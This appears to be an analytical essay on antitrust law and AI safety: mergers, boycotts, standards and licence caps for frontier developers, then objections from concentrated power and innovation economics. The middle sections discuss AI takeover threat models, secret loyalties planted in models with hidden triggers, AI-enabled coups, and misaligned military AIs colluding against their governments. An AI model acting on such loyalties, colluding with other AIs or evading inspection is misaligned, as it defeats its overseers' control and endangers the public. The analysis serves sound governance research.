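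The lowest possible Herfindahl-Hirschman index for a market of n companies is 10,000/n, when all are the same size. With five companies it is 2,000, which is above the threshold of 1,800 in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Any merger that leaves five or fewer developers is therefore presumed unlawful unless it raises the index by 100 points or less. A leader with 30% of the market could buy a newcomer with 1.5% without triggering this presumption, because the index would rise by only 90. The agencies might still object, since the guidelines also cover mergers that remove a potential competitor or entrench a dominant company.

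The merging developers' best defense would be to dispute how the market is defined. Suppose the four leaders together serve only 60% of customers, and ten followers, some offering open-weight models, serve 4% each. The leaders' shares fall to 18%, 18%, 15% and 9%. The same merger now raises the index from 1,114 to 1,384 and gives the merged company 24%, so neither presumption applies. This argument has some force because the followers are close behind. But it undermines the safety case for the merger, because developers close enough to compete for the same customers may soon be able to build the same dangerous systems.

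Companies can also try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that newcomers would enter the market quickly. Such entry would again defeat the purpose of a merger meant to limit the number of developers. The companies might also argue that combining their safety teams would produce a better product. A court would then ask whether they could have shared the safety work without merging, and whether the improvement made up for the competition that customers had lost.

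An agreement could remove a competitor without a merger, and OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious project might lead to such an agreement. A company may lawfully stop competing on its own. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. A court could then treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, depending on its terms.

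### Refusing to deal with newcomers

A coalition of leading developers might try to keep newcomers out by denying them research, chips or access to models. A single developer can usually refuse to share what it owns, but an agreement among several to refuse is much riskier legally. Courts are harshest when powerful companies press suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. If three leading developers told a chip maker that they would buy elsewhere unless it stopped supplying a newcomer, a court would probably condemn the threat as illegal per se.

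In the 1930s, doctors tried something similar against Group Health, a non-profit organisation set up by government employees in Washington. It charged its members in advance and paid doctors a salary. The American Medical Association and the local medical society conspired to stop doctors from working for Group Health, which needed them much as a new AI developer needs chips and researchers. A jury convicted both bodies of restraining trade, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in American Medical Association v. United States (1943).

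A club of competitors can also break the law by withholding its benefits from outsiders. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against by-laws that helped newspapers keep their local competitors out of a shared news agency. Leading developers who pooled safety research and denied it to newcomers could face a similar challenge if the research gave members an important commercial advantage. They could reduce the legal risk by admitting anyone who met published safety conditions, but the club would then no longer limit the number of developers.

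The members would also struggle to defend a boycott by calling the newcomer reckless. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court repeated a 1941 rule that competitors may not collude to stop a practice just because it is illegal. The 1941 case involved makers of women's clothing who had boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. A developer that believes a rival is breaking a safety law can report the rival to the authorities, and can decide on its own not to do business with it.

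### Safety standards written by existing developers

Courts are more willing to accept safety standards, which help buyers compare products and trust what they buy. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court noted that judges had upheld restrictions on how a company markets a dangerous product if they had no anticompetitive effect and served mainly to protect the public from harm or the company from liability. Two later decisions involved companies that used a standards body against a competitor.

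American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, had developed a version with a time delay. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the Society's boiler code, and he helped draft a letter asking the committee about such delays. The chairman sent a reply implying that they were unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to put customers off Hydrolevel's product. The Supreme Court held the Society liable because its officials appeared to speak for it, even though the Society had gained nothing.

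In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), Indian Head had wanted a private fire-safety association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings, in its electrical code. Many states and cities adopted that code as law. Steel manufacturers said that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturers had followed the association's rules, and their concern about fumes may have been sincere. The Supreme Court still let stand a jury's verdict against them, because people with a financial interest had packed a private body's vote.

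Existing developers can therefore write a safety test together, even if a small company would find it expensive. They get into legal trouble if they choose a test because newcomers will fail it, or if they vote on whether a competitor's model passes. Using independent experts, publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to somebody outside the industry would reduce that risk. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will face the same choices.

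Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that work on AI safety standards and testing usually helps competition. He would protect it unless safety is a pretext for a cartel or for shutting out rivals. His position is close to the distinction between incidental and intended entrenchment. A standard that happens to deter newcomers is usually defensible, but one that developers adopt to deter them is not, even if they sincerely believe that fewer developers would be safer.

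A standard that requires developers to stop work raises a different problem, because it limits the pace of development. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a contract under which every developer pauses when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and concludes that a court could well condemn it per se as a restriction of output. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason. Developers may still pause independently, or together if the law requires it. Felstead also notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research projects but excludes agreements that restrict output.

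Developers have had little official guidance on any of this. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of experts what the new guidelines should cover. Since customers who win an antitrust case can usually recover three times their losses, a cautious company may avoid even lawful cooperation.

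### A capped number of licences

If Congress passed a law that allowed only three companies to train frontier models, a fourth could not use antitrust law to overturn it, because the Sherman Act does not bind the federal government. The states have a similar protection, known as state-action immunity. In Parker v. Brown (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, which would have been illegal if the growers had agreed to do it among themselves.

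Private companies share a state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises what they do. North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats, ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied the board immunity because no disinterested state official had supervised the decision. If a state let existing AI developers run its licensing board, that board would also risk being denied immunity.

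Companies may also lobby for a cap. Petitioning immunity, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two 1960s cases, protects attempts to persuade the government, even when the aim is to get rid of competitors. In the second case, a small mining company accused a union and the large coal producers of seeking a higher minimum wage to drive small producers out of business. The Supreme Court held that such lobbying does not violate antitrust law. Three AI developers could therefore openly campaign for a law limiting the number of licences to three. The immunity does not cover a sham, such as a stream of baseless complaints intended only to delay a competitor.

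The engineers' case shows that the legality of a restriction can depend on who imposes it. In 1972, the year the government sued the Society, Congress passed the Brooks Act, which required federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like the Society's. The Supreme Court saw no contradiction, because one buyer's decision to ignore price did not entitle the sellers to impose it on every other buyer. The government also conceded that the Society could keep lobbying for such laws after losing the case.

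Official approval does not always protect companies from antitrust law. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had approved the Philadelphia merger before the Supreme Court blocked it. In 1940 the Court had held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials knew about it and tacitly approved. Developers who coordinated because an administration official encouraged them would therefore still risk antitrust liability. If the government issued only a limited number of licences, the holders would also remain subject to antitrust law and could not use their protected position to fix prices.

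A cap can be lawful and still be bad competition policy. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and in forty years it admitted no new major carrier. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged noticeably less than the airlines it regulated. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's power over routes and fares, although no court had found the system illegal under the Sherman Act.

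### What European law allows

The European Union's rules leave more room for benefits to society. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement may contain only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving these improvements, and it must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

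In 1999 the European Commission applied this exemption to an agreement among companies that sold nearly all of Europe's washing machines. They had promised to stop making or importing the least efficient models. The Commission counted the pollution avoided as well as the savings on electricity bills, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. AI developers could make a similar case for a promise not to release models that fail a particular safety test. They would find it much harder to defend an agreement to keep newcomers out, because the washing-machine companies kept competing with each other and anyone could still enter the market.

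A second route began with Wouters (2002), a case about a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The EU's Court of Justice found that the ban restricted competition but did not infringe Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for keeping lawyers independent and protecting clients' secrets. In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. The engineers would have had a better chance before this court, because it considered whether a restriction served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary.

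The Court narrowed that route in European Superleague (2023). Twelve football clubs had announced a breakaway competition, and the sport's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, threatened to punish the clubs and players who took part. The Court held that the Wouters reasoning does not apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, which must instead meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). It put FIFA and UEFA's rules in this category because they let the two bodies approve or refuse rival competitions without transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. A group of existing AI developers that decided which newcomers could enter would be in much the same position.

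The European Commission's draft merger guidelines give more weight to efficiencies, the benefits that a merger might bring, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026 and to explain how environmental resilience can help a merger win approval, as Law360 reported in *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Merging AI developers could try to present safety as a similar benefit. British law goes further by letting ministers decide some cases on public-interest grounds. In 2008 the government allowed Lloyds TSB to take over HBOS, a failing bank, to protect financial stability, although the competition authority had warned of harm to customers.

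### Exemptions from Congress

People who want to limit the number of developers can accept the American courts' rulings and still ask Congress for an exemption. Stevens wrote that the argument for monopoly in a particular industry "is properly addressed to Congress". The Supreme Court listed exemptions that Congress had already granted for farmers' cooperatives, insurance, the joint setting of rail and road freight rates, and newspapers that share their business operations. The decision against the engineers has no bearing on whether frontier AI deserves an exemption too.

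The existing exemptions are a weaker precedent for capping the number of developers than they seem, because they mostly let competitors cooperate, and several still ban shutting others out. Insurers, for example, remain liable for boycotts. The narrow exemption for safety talks that Amodei has requested resembles these laws more than a cap would. Laws like the one that created the Civil Aeronautics Board are a closer precedent for a cap, because they gave a public body control over who could enter the market.

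Congress can also withdraw an exemption or let it expire. It removed most of health insurers' exemption in 2021. After the case about financial aid, it allowed universities that admit students without regard to their finances to agree on how to assess need, but that exemption expired in 2022. An expiry date would suit an exemption for AI developers, since nobody knows how long the danger will last.

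Banking law offers the most direct model for a merger between AI developers. In 1966, three years after the banks lost the Philadelphia case, Congress accepted much of their argument and allowed bank mergers that harm competition if their benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. But in 1968 the Supreme Court held that banks relying on the new law must first show that they had made reasonable efforts to solve their problems without merging with a competitor. Under a similar law for AI, two developers that wanted to merge would have to explain why they could not get the same safety by sharing tests, accepting inspections or slowing down under a common rule.

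## The objection from concentrated power

Some critics of limiting the field to a few developers fear that one company, or a closed group of two or three, could cause a catastrophe by gaining power that no government, customer or competitor could check. A developer could gain this power without breaking antitrust law if it outpaced its rivals through better research. On this view, limiting the number of developers replaces one catastrophic risk with another.

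### How a short lead could become unchecked power

The mechanism Cotra described in June 2026 begins with people needing their own AI to defend themselves as AI gets better at finding flaws in software, committing fraud, writing propaganda and guiding drones. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI for protection against everyone else's.

At present that dependence is spread over several closely matched suppliers, and customers can switch between their models. Cotra expects this to change once AI can do AI research as well as people can. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, and today's lead of a few months would become a much larger gap in capability.

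Suppose the leader reaches that point three months before the runner-up and then advances ten times as fast as before. By the time the runner-up starts to accelerate, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. Vitalik (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, illustrates the scale in *Contra Scott on SURA* by contrasting the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

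With a gap that wide, nobody else's AI could protect people from the leader's. Cotra describes two ways the company might use its lead. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on it entirely. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

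The acceleration is the most disputed part of this account. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that today's feedback loop is probably too weak to cause runaway progress, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Naam reads the data as showing that running more AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. Naam expects to revise this view as the data change.

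However, Cotra's mechanism may not need a runaway loop, because in the example the tenfold pace has to last only three months. The size of the speedup still matters. If research only doubled in speed, the same three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old pace instead of 30. Anthropic, at least, is planning for strong feedback. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

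Governments might also act before the gap became too large to close. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an even more extreme possibility, that the first project to build AGI becomes the de facto world government. According to the paper, a private company is less likely to do this than a state or a group of states. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only export controls to remove Anthropic's two best models from public use.

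That reply depends on officials noticing in time, and it gives them the power instead of dispersing it. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought a corporate takeover was much less likely than nationalisation, in which the executive branch would decide what goals frontier models should have.

### The months that pay for safety work

One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level, so that each could check the others. Cotra concedes that this conflicts with preventing AI systems themselves from taking over, because a tighter race leaves developers less slack to make their models safe. Such a balance would also be hard to engineer precisely.

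The conflict is hard to escape because the leader's power and its time for safety work come from the same lead. A company three months ahead can spend up to three months on safety work before the runner-up catches up. If it spends them on getting further ahead instead, it gains the 30 months of progress in the example. Cutting the lead to one month reduces that possible gain to ten months, but leaves only one month for safety work.

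If a leading developer used its whole lead for caution, its rival would catch up and the leader would be no more powerful than before. The case for having few developers assumes that the leader would do this, or something close to it, but Cotra worries about a leader that would not.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which predates its plan for an international monopoly, compares a single Western project with several and concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

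Merging all the projects would give one organisation more resources and remove the rivals with both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also leave everyone else with worse AI, because a sole project could keep its best systems for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, because there is only one president and the White House can involve itself more deeply in one project than in five.

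A well-designed project could reduce these effects. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such promises would last. Competing companies have to serve their customers to stay in business, but a monopoly that promises to do so can change its mind, and the promise would be hardest to enforce once the monopoly had become powerful.

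Forethought weighs these costs against benefits it considers modest. It expects centralising to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not between the United States and China, but thinks regulation could achieve much of the same. It is less worried about stolen model weights than it might be, because a government could secure several projects or require them to secure themselves. Forethought calls its verdict very uncertain and says it could easily be wrong about regulation and security, since governments might fail to restrain several racing companies or be able to protect only one.

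The case for centralising also depends on how dangerous AI is. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose having one project instead of several would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, centralising removes only 2 points of takeover risk, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 50%, centralising removes 10 points, which outweighs the 5 it adds. The break-even point is a takeover risk of 25%. People with identical political views could therefore disagree about the right number of developers because they estimate the danger of the technology differently.

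Forethought compares one project with several, and most of its argument concerns the loss of the last competitor. That argument gives much less reason to prefer ten developers to three. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the choice between them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on drafts of Forethought's comparison, objects to a single dominant project even if it is well run. Cotton-Barratt likens it to Tolkien's One Ring, which gave its holder power over everyone else and corrupted those who used it. If one organisation could override everybody, all other people would live only as it allowed. They would lose something important even if it treated them kindly, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Cotton-Barratt considers it legitimate to win influence by persuading people or selling them things, because they can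 still refuse.

Cotton-Barratt argues that people behave well partly because they depend on others with similar power, so an organisation that needs nobody lacks that pressure and can become corrupt. It also attracts people who want to control it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might still be the best available option. Several projects would relieve much of the worry, though a small number could collude.

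### Coups that need few people

A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to work. In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which would then spread to every institution that adopted them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

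Having more developers would help against secret loyalties, because more outsiders would have the expertise to find them. It would also help against exclusive access, because a government under attack could defend itself with a rival developer's AI.

Having more developers might make an open coup easier. A president who wants an army of machines that obey personal orders needs only one willing supplier, and is more likely to find one among ten developers than among three. A law against buying such systems would protect the public better than setting any particular number of developers, if courts and legislators could still enforce it against the president.

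### Naam's case for many AI systems

Naam describes two possible sources of safety in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. In a "singleton" future, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build an extremely powerful system, and everyone relies on its good design. In a "plural" future, nearly everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from the resilience of many systems that check one another. Naam thinks history supports only the plural future.

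Naam developed the case in an interview in November 2026. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, moved to the United States at age three and grew up on family stories about a government that routinely lied. Naam argues on grounds of security as well as political freedom, saying that people who run websites and other infrastructure need good AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, so restricting access also makes it harder for them to defend themselves. Naam considers several closed laboratories much less risky than one and thinks open-weight models reduce the risk of monopoly further.

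The argument about defenders is most convincing for software, where the AI that finds a flaw can often help to repair it. It is weaker for pathogens, because protecting people from a disease takes much longer than patching software. When asked about misuse, Naam replies that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed remedies risk totalitarianism. This is a reason to accept a good deal of damage, but not damage that would leave no survivors. Naam seems to agree, and would reconsider if an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

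Naam would also like developers to check their AIs using other developers' AIs. Cotra describes how this could fail, given that developers train their systems in similar ways. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. Having many suppliers therefore protects against this less than one might expect.

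### Who could overrule Anthropic's founders

If only a few companies build frontier AI, the rules about who controls them become a public concern. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, describes its rules. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The holders of two special shares largely choose the directors.

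The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of these shares and uses it to elect a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The seven co-founders hold the other share through a separate company. That share gives them 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining three directors.

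Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's founders jointly vote a share that issuing more stock cannot dilute. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary stake in the company and still have a say in how to vote this share. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

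Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. The safety argument for them here is that investors who cannot outvote the founders cannot force them to release a model early. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, even after the founders' share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover slower. But the same protections also stop investors from restraining the company, so the public has to rely on the founders and the trust.

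The trust is an uncertain check. Its four members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. The trust also has a board majority only if it fills its seats. In early October one was vacant, loops noted, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie.

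In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen no explicit requirement that management let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's written rules look stricter. Its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own standards. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, so a public official has obtained a check on a private developer. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and unless the committee intervenes, the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether a model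 is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a board's formal authority can mean little in practice. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Even so, a board that had to stop a dangerous model would face the same pressure from employees and investors, with far more money at stake.

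### Duties for a small group

People who accept a small number of developers can still try to limit what those developers do with their position. Cotra proposes requiring companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone who wants it, which would stop a leader from hoarding its best systems. But customers can test only the models on sale, so a company could offer an older model and deny having a better one. Enforcing the rule would require someone to inspect what runs in the company's data centres.

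Even honest compliance would not make buyers equal to the seller, because the company could run a million copies while most customers could afford only a few. The duty can also conflict with safety policy, because officials may want fewer people to have a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos. Restricting sales to approved buyers would spread power only slightly more widely.

Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that prevent the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training in a different loyalty. Outsiders could question a model thousands of times and still miss a loyalty that only a secret phrase would activate. To rule that out, inspectors would need the training data and a record of who had changed it. Cotra accepts that both duties need a third party to verify them.

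Another proposal, which Forethought mentions, would confine a central project to pretraining and safety tests. Pretraining is the costly first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Private companies would do the rest and compete to sell the results. They would notice at once if the project raised its prices or favoured one of them, so its pricing and treatment of companies would need little inspection, but they would not notice if it kept back a better model. One version of the plan lets the project build AI researchers for its own use, and these produce the runaway lead in Cotra's account.

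Governments could instead regulate the developers as utilities, setting their prices and requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms. These rules would be the easiest to enforce from outside, because overcharged customers can complain. But they are designed to prevent abuses like overcharging, so they would not address Cotra's fear of a developer that no longer needs to sell anything.

Forethought suggests limiting the leader's advantage more directly by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. This would keep rivals close to the leader, but it relies on measuring the best model honestly, and thieves could steal the weights from any buyer as well.

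Without inspection, a government could enforce fair prices and equal service but could not detect a hidden model or a model's hidden loyalty. If a model were more capable than the inspectors examining it, they would need another AI's help, and if only one company made frontier AI, they would have to borrow that AI from the company under inspection. A second independent developer would make inspection more credible as well as give customers a choice.

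### Three developers, ten, or one bloc

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much each additional developer adds. Suppose n equally capable developers each reach AI that can do AI research at a random moment in the same year. On average, the first leads the second by 12/(n + 1) months. Suppose also that each rival has an independent 50% chance of discovering and exposing a secret loyalty in the leader's models. The third column again assumes that research becomes ten times faster.

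| Developers | Average lead of first over second | Lead measured in progress at the old pace | Chance that a rival exposes the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rival | No rival | 0% |
| 2 | 4 months | 40 months | 50% |
| 3 | 3 months | 30 months | 75% |
| 5 | 2 months | 20 months | 94% |
| 10 | 1.1 months | 11 months | 99.8% |

Most of the gain in exposure comes from the first two rivals, but the lead keeps shrinking as more developers join. Measured by the size of the lead, ten developers are much safer than three, though each has less time for safety work.

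But a limit would mostly keep out followers. If seven newcomers always remained well behind the three leaders, the gap between first and second would stay at three months. The newcomers would still employ people able to examine the leaders' models and give customers an alternative, but they could not match a leader that had begun to accelerate.

The model also depends on rivals wanting to expose one another, but a few companies might prefer to act together. In a repeated game, three developers can keep a safety pact more easily than ten can, and the same is true of a pact to stay silent. If three developers had a 40% chance of acting as a bloc and ten had a 10% chance, the chance of exposure would fall to 45% with three and 90% with ten. In that case, developers' independence from the leader matters more than how many developers there are. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic but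 also holds non-voting shares in it, Lichtenberg reports, so it profits when Anthropic does well.

Some supporters of safety hope that companies that care about alignment will form a bloc. Under a strategy known as Plan C, these companies would widen their lead over the others, agree among themselves to pause just before AI became truly dangerous, and work together on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the others caught up. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to leave room for this plan because he sees it as a way for careful people to use a lead well. Vitalik replies that in practice it amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If every group acted on that belief, everyone would be worse off.

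Good intentions do not fully answer Vitalik's objection, because people outside the bloc would have no say in what it built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, shares the concern but draws a different conclusion. If a handful of superintelligent systems will control armies and the information people see, he wants democratic processes to decide what those systems value. He also wants international agreements, with hardware checks to make sure developers comply.

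Two or three developers are therefore better than one only while they remain willing to expose each other. An outsider that has joined none of their agreements and can still reach the frontier is the hardest for them to bring into a bloc. A cap on the number of developers would exclude that outsider.

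## The objection from innovation economics

Other critics expect a small group of protected developers to invent less, improve their products slowly, and charge more for them. Economists have debated since the 1940s how the number of firms in a market affects innovation. They have much firmer findings on the harm done by a monopoly than on the difference between three firms and ten.

### What a monopolist gains from a better product

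In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would gain from the same invention. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year and could earn 15 with a better product. Innovating is worth only 5 a year to it, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer that earns nothing today and would take over the whole market gains all 15. If the invention costs the equivalent of 8 a year, only the newcomer will pay for it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect.

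Arrow considered a monopolist that newcomers cannot challenge. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes a reply by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, which applies when newcomers can enter. Suppose a newcomer with the better product would earn 6 and leave the old monopolist with 4, because the two would compete on price. The monopolist would earn 15 instead of 4 by getting the product first, a gain of 11, while the newcomer would gain only 6. A dominant company may therefore innovate hard to keep others out. A cap of one developer would remove the threat of newcomers and bring back Arrow's result. With a cap of three, any pressure to innovate would have to come from each developer's two rivals.

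Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with some market power drive much of technical progress because they can expect to profit from their inventions. If rivals could copy a better product so fast that it earned 3 a year instead of 15, nobody would pay 8 to develop it. Frontier developers face a milder version of this problem, since open-weight models catch up within four to ten months and a new model has to earn back most of its cost before then.

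Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. A company has reason to innovate if a better product would win it customers and if it can keep enough of the profit before others imitate it. It may also need skills or technology that another company has. None of this depends directly on the number of companies. But when only two or three are working on the same problem, each could lose customers to the others, and a merger removes some of that pressure. Shapiro would presume that such a merger slows innovation unless the companies can show otherwise.

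That presumption might have changed the Federal Trade Commission's 2004 decision not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, relied on the lack of any general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that economists have found no general link, but thinks they know enough about this kind of case, because whichever company finished second could still have won patients with a better treatment. Two frontier developers that wanted to merge would be in a similar position if their customers could switch.

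### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to measure the relationship. It covers 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measures innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It measures competition by subtracting each industry's average profit margin, after the cost of capital, from 1. An industry with a margin of 10% scores 0.9, and one with a margin of zero scores 1.

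Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 5%, and then fell. The peak was close to the median industry, so many industries lay on each side of it. A successful invention can itself raise a company's margin, which would make competition look weak where innovation was strong. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government decisions, including the Thatcher privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

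Their explanation depends on how close the companies are. Suppose two equally advanced companies earn 5 each, and one that pulled ahead would earn 12, a gain of 7. Tougher competition cuts the profit of equals to 1 and the leader's to 10, so pulling ahead now brings a gain of 9. For a company that has fallen behind and earns nothing, drawing level would once have brought a gain of 5 but now brings only 1. Tougher competition therefore gives equals more reason to pull ahead and followers less reason to catch up, so more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower.

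Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough together that competition probably spurs all three to innovate. The curve's implications are less clear for a company such as Meta, which might give up if catching up earned it little. The curve also can't show how many developers would be best, because it relates innovation to profit margins. Two companies in a price war can score as more competitive than ten that avoid one. Frontier developers that run at a loss would score above 1, the top of the scale, although much of their loss comes from spending on research.

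Later studies disagree about whether the relationship between competition and innovation is an inverted U. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen report inverted Us in Swiss, Dutch and French data, but a negative relationship in one American study and a positive one in a Spanish study. They judge that the curve has held up reasonably well and that, on average, more competition goes with more innovation. They also cite a study of prosecuted American cartels, which found that members innovated more while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors broke them up, apparently because the members had more money for research.

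Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, quotes the economist Massimo Motta, who thought that an intermediate level of competition might be best for innovation, but that the only robust conclusion was that a monopoly or cartel does worse than a competitive market. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single AI project to innovate quickly, but a much smaller one if there are three developers.

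### When Bell had to share its patents

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran nearly all of America's telephones. The company also made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of any business outside telecommunications. The decree made 7,820 patents freely available, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

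To measure how other inventors used Bell's patents, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited them. They compared these counts with those for about 70,000 patents that had other owners but matched Bell's in year of publication, technical field and number of citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents were cited more often from 1955, by which time companies could have known what the settlement would contain, until around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

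Over the first five years, follow-on invention was 17% higher than expected from the comparison group. It rose most among start-ups and individual inventors, by 32%, compared with about 6% among large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents, but this decline was smaller than the gain elsewhere.

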